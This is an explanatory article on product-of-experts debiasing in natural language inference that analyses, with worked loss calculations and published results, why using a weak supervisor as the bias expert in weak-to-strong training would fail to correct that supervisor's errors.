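# Using the weak supervisor itself as the bias expert in product-of-experts training

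## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Product-of-experts training is a way to keep a model from relying on a known shortcut in its training data. Researchers in natural language processing took it up around 2019, after finding that classifiers often earned good test scores by picking up surface cues that happen to go with the right answer. The method combines two models by multiplying their probabilities, an idea that goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 2002. One model, the bias expert, already makes the predictions that the cue supports, and it stays fixed during training. The main model trains in combination with the expert and afterwards works alone.

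Weak-to-strong training comes from AI alignment research and addresses how to train a capable model when the only labels come from a less capable source. A small model, the weak supervisor, labels the data, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels. The student usually ends up better than its supervisor but copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. The proposal is to treat those mistakes as a bias and use the supervisor itself as the bias expert.

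### Adding the expert's logits

A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if a model sorting statements into true and false gives one statement logits of 2 for "true" and 0 for "false", softmax gives e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, for "true" and 12% for "false". The usual measure of how bad a prediction is, called the loss, is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. Here the loss is 0.13 if the label is "true" and 2.13 if it is "false". Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so a single number (here 2) describes the prediction.

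Write w for the expert's logits and m for the main model's. Both Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, add the two class by class during training:

e = w + m

They then compute the cross-entropy on softmax(e) instead of softmax(m). Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities and renormalising. If the expert's logit for "true" is 2 and the main model's is 1, the sum is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.88 × 0.73 for "true" and 0.12 × 0.27 for "false", and the first product is also 95% of the total.

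The expert's parameters stay frozen, so the loss updates only the main model. At test time the expert is removed, leaving the main model's own 73% in the example. The method works because examples that the expert already predicts correctly produce smaller updates to the main model, as *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) explains, so the main model has less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

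One of Clark and colleagues' tasks is answering questions about pictures. In their training data, "2" is a common answer to questions that begin "How many", but in their test data it is rare. Their expert therefore receives only the type of question, not the picture, and learns the typical answers while the main model trains alongside it. Any kind of predictor can serve as the expert, which Clark and colleagues count as an advantage. More recently, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the method to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

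### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses an experiment to simulate a future problem, humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model takes the place of the human supervisor. The experiments include 22 language classification datasets.

1. Split the dataset in half, keeping related items (questions about the same passage, say) on the same side.
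2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half with gold labels, meaning labels from an independent source that the experiment takes as correct. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the supervisor on the second half and record its predictions.
4. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on those predictions.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best one could hope for from the student.

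The supervisor labels data it did not train on, so its labels include the errors it makes on new data. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They ran similar experiments on chess puzzles and on reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a human preferred.

They score the outcome by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

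PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. In their experiment with image classifiers, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels, and the same model reached a ceiling of 74.9% with gold labels. The student closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, a PGR of 41.5%. A second student, built on a less capable vision model, reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR measures how much of a particular model's ability the weak labels bring out, so a student with a higher PGR can be less accurate than another.

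On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. In chess, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, where they recovered roughly 10%.

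Researchers still use PGR, although those models are now old. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, with a small open-weight Qwen model as supervisor and a larger one as student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Instances of Claude, working largely unsupervised, then closed almost all of the remaining gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production, which is a reason to treat any single PGR as specific to one dataset and one pair of models.

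The supervisor's predictions can become training labels in three forms. If the supervisor assigns 80% to "true" for a statement, a soft label is the full distribution, 80% and 20%. A sampled label is a random draw from that distribution, so it is "true" 80% of the time. A hard label is the most probable class, "true", and would be the same if the supervisor had assigned 99%. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and reward modelling, and hard labels for chess. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the expected loss on sampled labels equals the loss on soft labels. This does not hold for hard labels, and the difference matters a good deal once the supervisor also serves as the expert.

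### How far students copy the supervisor's errors

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor, including its errors, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from plain training on unlimited data. With limited data, students don't fully reproduce the supervisor.

Agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is one measure of how closely the student imitates the supervisor. In plain weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, across all their tasks and model sizes. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must share some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, they make the same mistake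 on at least 10%. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) likewise found agreement between 0.87 and 0.90 for plain training across the student sizes it tried.

Two models can independently get the same hard question wrong, though, so shared mistakes need not be copied. The training curves are better evidence of copying, because they follow a single student as it sees more of the supervisor's labels. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then started to fall well before it had gone through the data once. This is an unusual kind of overfitting. A model normally overfits by memorising examples it has seen repeatedly, but this student had seen each example at most once and was instead picking up the supervisor's general pattern of errors.

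Burns and colleagues estimated the loss from this copying by stopping training when accuracy on gold labels peaked. Real applications have no gold labels, so this is only a diagnostic. On reward modelling, it raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the weak labels. These losses are sizeable for a method whose PGR is well under one half on many tasks, and preventing the copying might recover some of them.

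Theoretical work since then mostly agrees that longer exposure to weak labels can hurt. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a small neural network that learns from a linear one. They find that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early on and can get worse with overtraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training, based on error bounds for classification. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that in linear regression the student beats its teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples is in an intermediate range, because with too few it lacks signal and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise.

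However, Burns and colleagues report that larger students agree with the supervisor less than smaller students do, especially where the supervisor is wrong, even though the larger students have more capacity to imitate and trained on the same objective. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. If so, larger students copy fewer errors, and a method for removing those errors would help them less.

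How reassuring this is depends on the kind of error. In a synthetic test, Burns and colleagues gave the supervisor a subset of the student's own input features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student hardly improved on it. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped labels, which no model can predict, the student did far better than its labels. In the most extreme version, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, phrased as somebody's opinion, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. They warn that future models, with long exposure to human text, may be very good at predicting human errors, so today's results could overstate how well the method will work.

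Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for squared loss and linear students. A student that simply projects its labels onto the functions it can represent inherits the part of the supervisors' error that lies among those functions and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. So the errors that need a remedy are the ones the student can represent, and a model of the supervisor would also predict these errors.

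### Treating the supervisor as the bias

Burns and colleagues describe their setting as a "particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown". Most debiasing methods, including Clark and colleagues', start from a bias that somebody has already identified. For example, a person notices that question types predict answers and builds a model that uses only question types. Nobody can specify a weak supervisor's errors in this way, because they come from its general lack of capability.

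Sanh and colleagues had already found a way to train a bias expert without a description of the bias. Their expert was a small language model with 4 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way on the same data as the 110-million-parameter main model. When they examined its confident mistakes, they found that it had learned on its own the shortcuts that other researchers had identified by hand, which suggests that a small model can represent a bias nobody has specified.

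Weak-to-strong training already includes a model that can serve as the bias expert, the weak supervisor. It is smaller than the student, and it is the one model certain to contain the unwanted errors, because it made them. Its logits on every training example have already been computed, so reusing them takes almost no extra compute. The proposal is to freeze the supervisor, add its logits to the student's, train the combination on the supervisor's labels, and remove the supervisor at test time. The hope is that the supervisor's logits will account for its characteristic errors, so that the student has no training incentive to copy them and relies on its own better grasp of the task. Other methods also aim to reduce the copying, such as adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, but none of them reuses the supervisor so directly.

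*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on gold labels, so a way to narrow it is still needed. No published experiment seems to have used the weak supervisor itself as the bias expert in product-of-experts training. Any argument for or against the proposal therefore has to rely on the loss function and on related results.

The difficulty is that the supervisor's errors and correct labels come from the same predictions. An expert that accounts for the errors therefore also accounts for the correct labels, and the training data doesn't mark which are which.

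## How does product-of-experts training remove a bias in natural language inference?

Much of the evidence for product-of-experts training comes from one task, natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the pets are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick. Most of the work uses SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MNLI, which has about 433,000 sentence pairs from a wider range of writing.

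### Cues that give the label away

To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The workers fell into habits that left traces in the text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained only on the hypotheses got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. The classifier beat this baseline without seeing the premises, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

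Negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are all signs of contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every training example containing "nobody is" has the contradiction label. Entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the SNLI instructions encouraged this, because they use dogs in a field as their example.

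Another cue is the word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in 261, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will usually be right on these pairs. To detect models that do this, they built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis in HANS reuses the premise's words, but only half of them follow from the premise. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

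Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all of the entailed half of HANS right. They mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. One of the four was BERT, a language model that was then the state of the art.

Gururangan and colleagues saw two problems with removing a bias by deleting the training examples that a cue-based classifier already gets right. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral examples, so it becomes a cue against contradiction. The deleted examples also teach real facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

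He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, used a classifier built on word overlap and negation to choose which training examples to delete, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. When they kept every example and used the same classifier as the bias expert, accuracy was 81.7%. They argue that the bias lies in the relation between a sentence's words and the label, which can change outside the training data, and not in the words themselves, which the sentence needs.

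### Separating the cue from the rest of the evidence

Clark and colleagues justify the method with a short derivation. They split an example x with label y into the biased features x_b (say, whether the hypothesis contains a negation) and everything else, x_r.

1. The probability of a label given the whole example is p(y | x_b, x_r).
2. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(y | x_r) × p(x_b | y, x_r).
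3. Assume that x_b and x_r are independent once the label is known. The second factor then simplifies to p(x_b | y).
4. By Bayes' rule again, p(x_b | y) = p(y | x_b) × p(x_b) / p(y).
5. The factor p(x_b) is the same for every label, so it drops out, leaving p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) × p(y | x_b) / p(y).

Clark and colleagues also drop p(y), which is the same for all three labels in MNLI. This leaves a product of two predictions, one from the cue and one from the rest of the example. The expert makes the first, and the main model, trained so that the product fits the labels, should learn to make the second. This is useful because nobody can remove the cue from a sentence and train on the result directly.

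The same result follows from the loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true label frequencies. With gold labels, the combined prediction softmax(w + m) therefore approaches p(y | x), the frequency of each gold label among examples like x. Solving for the main model's logits gives:

m = log p(y | x) − log p_expert(y | x) + a constant

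The constant is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state this as a ratio, with the best main model's probabilities proportional to p(y | x) divided by the expert's probabilities. This formula holds without the independence assumption, which we need only to interpret the result as the prediction from x_r alone.

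Suppose the task has two equally common labels, "contradiction" and "not a contradiction", and 80% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, which is odds of 4 to 1. In one group of examples with this word, the rest of the pair gives odds of 3 to 1 against a contradiction. Under the independence assumption the odds multiply, giving 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, or a 57% chance of contradiction. An ordinary classifier learns the 57% and predicts "contradiction". In product-of-experts training, the expert accounts for the factor of 4, so the main model learns the remaining odds of 1/3, or a 25% chance of contradiction, and predicts "not a contradiction".

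On data like the training set, the ordinary classifier is right on 57% of these examples and the main model on 43%. If people at test time use "nobody" regardless of the label, the main model is right 75% of the time. So some loss of accuracy on the original data is part of how the method works. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the main model departs from the best answer on the training distribution exactly when the expert gives that answer a higher probability than it has in the data. Here the expert gives "contradiction" a probability of 80%, while its probability in the data is 57%.

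The independence assumption is strong. Among contradictions, "nobody" is surely more common when the premise is about people, so the cue and the premise are related even after we know the label. Clark and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test what happens when the assumption fails. They added a token at the start of each hypothesis that usually matched the label, and another at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. They gave the expert only the first token.

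When the last token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the expert's contribution. It gave the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, below the 33% an unbiased model would give, so it had learned the bias in reverse. It still reached 71.9% accuracy on test data where the first token was random, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model that never had a useful cue to learn. Clark and colleagues responded by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the expert on each example.

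### What each training example contributes

He and colleagues arrive at the same sum of logits from a different direction, which they call residual fitting. They first fit a classifier to features that should be insufficient for the task, such as the hypothesis alone. Then they freeze it and fit a second classifier to whatever the first leaves unexplained. The resulting loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus one extra term:

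log Σ p_expert(k) × p_main(k), summed over the classes k

The extra term is large when both models put high probability on the same class, so it discourages the main model from making the same predictions as the expert. If the expert is uniform, the term is constant and doesn't affect training. If the expert is certain of the correct label, the term's gradient cancels that of the ordinary loss, and the main model learns nothing from the example.

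Sanh and colleagues work through the cases in between. With two classes, let w and m be the expert's and main model's logits for the gold label, and let p be the combined probability they give it. Training on one example then pushes m up with strength 1 − p. The table shows this push for a main model with m = 1, which on its own gives the gold label a probability of 73%.

| Expert on this example | w | Expert's probability for the gold label | Combined probability | Push on m |
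|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | −3 | 5% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 50% | 73% | 0.27 |
| Confident and right | 3 | 95% | 98% | 0.02 |

When the expert is uncertain, the push is 0.27, the same as in ordinary training. When the expert is confident and wrong, the push is more than three times as strong, and it continues after the main model has learned the right answer. At m = 5, the main model already gives the gold label more than 99% probability, and ordinary training would push with a strength of only 0.007. The product still pushes with a strength of 0.12, because the main model also has to outweigh the expert's mistake. When the expert is confident and right, the example has almost no effect.

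Suppose 100 examples contain "nobody", 80 of them are labelled as contradictions, and the main model doesn't yet react to the word (m = 0). In ordinary training, every example pushes with strength 0.5. The 80 contradictions push towards "contradiction" with a total of 40 and the other 20 push back with 10, so the model starts to learn the cue. If we add an expert that gives "contradiction" a probability of 80% on all 100 examples, each contradiction pushes with only 0.2 and each of the others with 0.8. Both totals are then 16, so the pushes cancel and the model doesn't start to learn the cue.

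The cancellation works because the expert is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. If the expert gave "contradiction" 95% on the same examples, the 80 contradictions would push the main model toward "contradiction" with a total of 4, and the other 20 would push it away with a total of 19. The main model would learn to treat "nobody" as evidence against a contradiction, and from that word alone would give "contradiction" only 17%. Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this: past a certain threshold, debiasing gets worse as the expert's calibration error grows. They also found that commonly used experts were poorly calibrated.

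The 20 examples on which the gold label and the expert disagree cancel the cue. Sanh and colleagues say they use the gold labels to recognise the expert's errors, and they checked that MNLI contains examples on which their expert is confident and wrong. The method weakens as such examples become rarer. When they added an artificial cue that revealed nearly every label, the debiased model's accuracy dropped too.

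Clark and colleagues also point out that the main model has little need to solve examples that the expert gets right, which effectively shrinks the training data. They would prefer a method that made the main model solve those examples by other means, but summing the logits can't do that.

### Results on MNLI and HANS

The small expert that Sanh and colleagues used was a model called TinyBERT, which reached 67% accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning. To find out what it had learned, they sorted 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence:

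- It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them. Nearly all of these, 43% of the total, had a negation in the hypothesis.
- It had predicted entailment for 51%. In 43% of the total, the two sentences also had five or more words in common.
- It had predicted neutral for only 3%.

So 86% of the confident mistakes fit either the negation cue or the overlap cue. The overlap figure is weaker evidence than the negation figure, since many ordinary sentence pairs probably share five words. Sanh and colleagues looked mainly for known cues and note that there could be others. For example, they noticed that the expert often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained negative words such as "dull" or "boring".

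They then trained BERT-base with TinyBERT as the expert. They repeated each run six times, because scores on HANS vary a lot between runs. The table gives average accuracies in percent. "Hard MNLI" contains only test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (the expert) | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
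| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| BERT-base, both losses combined | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, where the word-overlap cue gives the wrong answer, rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. The derivation predicts this trade-off. The gain on the non-entailed half overstates the improvement, because the main model also lost 17 points on the entailed half. Its average over both halves rose by only about 6 points, from 62% to 69%. Some of the change comes from the model predicting "entailment" less often in general. Even after debiasing, its accuracy on the non-entailed half was only slightly better than chance.

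There was also no gain on Hard MNLI, although nearly half of TinyBERT's confident mistakes involved negation in the hypothesis. An expert that targets the cue seems to do better. Xiong and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model as the expert and raised BERT's accuracy on a similar hard set from 76.8% to 79.4%, but lost one point on ordinary MNLI. TinyBERT doesn't target any one cue, so its effect is spread across whatever it learned.

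Adding some ordinary cross-entropy to the product-of-experts loss recovers much of the lost accuracy but loses about half of the gain on HANS. In a question-answering task, Sanh and colleagues found that the combination lost less accuracy on the original test than the product-of-experts loss alone and did better on adversarial versions. They suggest that the small model had learned useful knowledge in that task, so removing all of it did harm. After training on SNLI, the product-of-experts loss alone did better than ordinary training on four of seven further tests and worse on three.

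Sanh and colleagues then varied the size of the expert from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the expert got stronger, accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose up to a point, and accuracy on MNLI fell, slowly at first and then sharply. With the largest expert, the main model got 97% on the non-entailed half, but only 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI, below the 33% that guessing would give. This model has learned to avoid the answers the expert would give rather than to reason about sentences.

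They attribute this to a stronger expert being confidently right on more examples, which the main model then ignores, and confidently wrong on fewer. Miscalibration may also contribute, since the expert trained on the same examples as the main model and could have become overconfident on them. Xiong and colleagues tested the effect of calibration directly, using an expert with the same architecture as the main model but trained on only part of MNLI. Recalibrating the expert raised the main model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. The HANS gain is less certain than the MNLI gain because it is smaller than the spread between runs of the uncalibrated version.

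Simpler methods can do about as well on HANS. Clark and colleagues used an expert built from word-overlap features, and the product raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%. Reweighting, which adds no logits and gives each example less weight the more probability the expert assigned to its label, raised it to 69.2%. They saw high variance between runs and suspected that the product made it worse. On one of their synthetic datasets, the product clearly beat reweighting, by 77.3% to 70.4%. The cue in that dataset only ruled out one wrong answer, so the expert gave the correct class about 50% probability on almost every example, and reweighting gave nearly all examples about the same weight.

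### Tests from 2026

Partial-input cues still appear in newer benchmarks. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a test on TruthfulQA-v2, a benchmark in which a model chooses the truthful answer from two options. A language model fine-tuned on the answers alone, without the questions, reached 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports the opposite. Two 27-billion-parameter models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the random baseline of 33%. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. A low score from a classifier trained on the hypotheses would be stronger evidence, because a model can learn the habits of a particular group of annotators only by seeing their labels.

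The 2026 work closest to the method is *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. It reports that debiasing lowered SNLI accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. However, there are several reasons not to rely on it. It gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. It labels the comparison meant to show the best debiasing strength "simulated." The example weights it lists also don't follow from its formula. At the stated confidences of 38% and 87%, the formula makes one weight about 3.5 times the other, but the listed weights differ by a factor of almost 9.

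The loss multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a weight that shrinks as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident, whatever the label is. Despite the title, this isn't a product of experts, which would add the two models' logits. Under this loss, an example that the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong counts for less than average, whereas in a product of experts it would give the strongest correction.

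## What changes when the bias expert also wrote the labels?

The proposal seems to have a precedent. Sanh and colleagues used a small language model as the bias expert for one about 27 times its size, and the larger model became more robust. They did not restrict the small model's input or architecture. A weak supervisor and its student look like the same kind of pair. Sanh and colleagues also compare their method to knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a frozen teacher's predictions, with the small model as the teacher.

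However, Sanh and colleagues train on MNLI's gold labels, not on labels from their bias expert. Weak-to-strong training is a form of pseudo-labelling, which means training on another model's predictions. The proposal therefore keeps their expert but drops the gold labels that revealed its errors.

### Labels computed from the expert

In debiasing, people label the data first, and researchers then fit an expert to those labels. The expert fits them imperfectly, and the main model learns from what the expert leaves unexplained. In the proposal, the labels are computed from the supervisor's own predictions, so the supervisor leaves almost nothing unexplained.

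If TinyBERT's 67% accuracy held on MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, its predictions would differ from the gold labels on roughly 130,000 of them. A weak supervisor with the same accuracy would make as many mistakes, but if it also wrote the hard training labels, its predictions would match all of them.

In Burns and colleagues' setup, the supervisor's errors are visible on the half of each dataset where it trained on gold labels, but the student never trains on that half.

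### The missing corrections

The main model gets its strongest updates from one of Sanh and colleagues' three groups of examples, the one where the expert is confident and wrong, meaning that its answer differs from the label. When the supervisor is also the expert, its answer always matches a hard label, because that label is the supervisor's most probable class. This group is therefore empty, however inaccurate the supervisor is.

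We can work out from the loss what this does to training. Let y be the labelled class, and let p_w and p_m be the supervisor's and student's probabilities. The product gives the labelled class the probability

p(y) = p_w(y) × p_m(y) / Σ p_w(k) × p_m(k), summed over the classes k

Since y is the supervisor's most probable class, no p_w(k) is larger than p_w(y). The denominator is therefore at most p_w(y), so p(y) is at least p_m(y). With the supervisor's hard labels, the push towards the label, 1 − p(y), is never stronger than in ordinary training, where it is 1 − p_m(y). With gold labels, by contrast, the product strengthens some updates and weakens others. The limit on the push also applies to Burns and colleagues' chess puzzles, which had hard labels.

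Take a false statement that the supervisor labels "true" with 95% confidence, and a student that leans the other way and gives "false" 73%. The update depends on the method:

- **Product of experts with the gold label:** a push of 0.88 towards "false".
- **Ordinary training on the supervisor's label:** a push of 0.73 towards "true".
- **Product of experts with the supervisor's label:** a push of 0.12 towards "true".

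Using the weak supervisor as the bias expert reduces the push to copy its mistake from 0.73 to 0.12. But the push depends only on the label and the two models' logits, so a true statement with the same logits would get the same reduction. Where the supervisor is wrong, its hard label never pushes the student towards the right answer.

Sampled labels sometimes differ from the supervisor's top choice, but this doesn't help. Suppose a calibrated supervisor is 95% confident on 1,000 true-or-false statements, so it is wrong on about 50. Sampling flips about 50 labels at random. Only two or three of the flips correct a mistake, and the other 47 or so make a right label wrong. The flipped labels again produce strong updates, but nearly all of these updates are in the wrong direction. Soft labels have the same expected loss as sampled ones, so they don't add corrections either.

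The original method needs labels more reliable than the expert, because it treats the label as correct whenever the two disagree. Sanh and colleagues report that the confident errors of their expert, TinyBERT, fall in a region of the training data where earlier work had found many mislabelled examples. With MNLI's gold labels, enough of the disagreements are still real errors by the expert for the method to work. When the expert is also the supervisor, its hard labels are exactly as reliable as it is, so they don't meet the method's need for more reliable labels.

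Clark and colleagues let the main model learn how much weight to give the expert on each example, but this would not help when the expert also wrote the labels. In their synthetic test, the weight fell to about 0 where the cue was unreliable and was about 1.9 elsewhere. The model could learn this because gold labels contradicted the expert on the unreliable examples. With the supervisor's hard labels, a larger weight on the expert lowers the loss on every example, so the model would learn a large weight everywhere.

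Changing the loss can't separate the truth from the supervisor's error using the labels alone. Li and Cai point out that a supervisor's output is the truth plus an error, and that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the error leaves the output unchanged. They construct two cases with identical inputs and identical supervisor outputs. In one, training on a given supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 compared with that supervisor, and in the other it raises it by 1. Using several supervisors helps only partly, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. These results are for linear students and squared loss. A pretrained student can beat its supervisor because it also has knowledge that doesn't come from the labels.

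### An expert that reads the whole input

Most debiasing experts get only part of the input, and He and colleagues take good performance from such an expert as a sign of dataset bias. That inference fails for a weak supervisor because it gets the whole input, so its good performance mostly shows that it can do the task.

He and colleagues' results also suggest that the main model loses more accuracy when its expert captures more of the task. They trained three experts on SNLI, with accuracies of 61.8% (hypothesis only), 76.7% (hand-built features such as word overlap) and 81.2% (the summed word vectors of both sentences). ESIM, a recurrent network that reaches 88.0% with ordinary training, fell to 86.3%, 79.2% and 62.3% when trained with these experts. BERT fell less, from 90.8% to 89.8%, 86.5% and 84.7%. He and colleagues suspect that the summed word vectors carry real information about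 meaning and that the main model then discards it. A strong student would probably resemble BERT more than ESIM, but all of these models learned from gold labels.

Clark and colleagues' derivation also depends on the expert's input. If the expert gets the whole example, the biased features x_b include every feature and the rest, x_r, is empty. The independence assumption then holds trivially, and the main model's term, p(y | x_r), reduces to p(y), the overall frequency of each class. In a balanced task with two classes, that is 50% per class for every example.

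A more generous reading defines x_b as whatever the small model can extract from the input, and x_r as what only the larger model can use. We need this reading for Sanh and colleagues' results too, since TinyBERT also reads both sentences in full. The reading makes sense there because the gold label depends on both x_b and x_r.

Suppose a calibrated supervisor gives "true" 80% on each of 100 statements, and the student knows a fact that separates the 80 true ones from the 20 false ones. With gold labels, the fact predicts the label, so the student learns to use it. If the supervisor provides hard labels, all 100 are "true". If it provides sampled labels, a random 80 or so are "true". Either way the fact predicts nothing. Once we know what the supervisor extracted from the input, the rest has no bearing on the label:

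p(y | x_b, x_r) = p(y | x_b)

With soft or sampled labels, the right-hand side is the supervisor's prediction, so the expert fully accounts for it. With hard labels, the expert leaves only the supervisor's uncertainty about its own answer unexplained. The student's extra knowledge doesn't help explain the labels in either case.

### A bias that is mostly right at test time

He and colleagues consider a cue a bias if its relation to the label changes between training and test. Clark and colleagues accordingly look for an expert that should do very poorly on the test data.

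In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, the training and test examples come from the same datasets, so a supervisor that is right on 70% of one should be right on about 70% of the other. But the supervisor writes the training labels, so its answer matches them 100% of the time and the gold labels 70% of the time. This counts as a bias by He and colleagues' definition, but an unusual one, because the supervisor's answer is still a good predictor of the gold label. With two classes and no other evidence, a model should favor the answer of a supervisor with 70% accuracy by a logit of about 0.85. Product-of-experts training was designed for cues that should get a logit of 0 at test time.

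| | Cue-based expert | TinyBERT | Weak supervisor on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the labels? | People | People | The supervisor |
| How much of the input does the expert see? | Part of it, or a few simple features | All | All |
| Do its errors show up as disagreement with the label? | Yes | Yes | Never with hard labels, only at random with sampled ones |
| Does what it predicts stop holding at test time? | Yes, as with a negation cue | In part: the cues fail, other knowledge holds | Not where it is right, which is most of the time |

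### When the expert's errors run out

Two experiments with an artificial cue, called a cheating feature, come closest to the proposal. Sanh and colleagues added a prefix to each hypothesis in the first 20,000 MNLI training examples: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The prefix matched the gold label with probability p and otherwise named one of the two wrong labels. They trained TinyBERT on these examples, used it as the expert for BERT-base, and tested on examples where the prefix was uninformative.

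TinyBERT soon relied on the prefix, and its test accuracy fell to 0% at p = 0.9. (Following a random prefix would give 33%, so the test prefixes may always have named a wrong label.) From p = 0.6 up, BERT-base lost accuracy faster with ordinary training than with the product of experts. As p approached 1, the product of experts also declined. Sanh and colleagues attribute this to a "few-shot regime", in which very few examples remain where the prefix misleads the expert. There are about 2,000 such examples at p = 0.9 and about 200 at p = 0.99.

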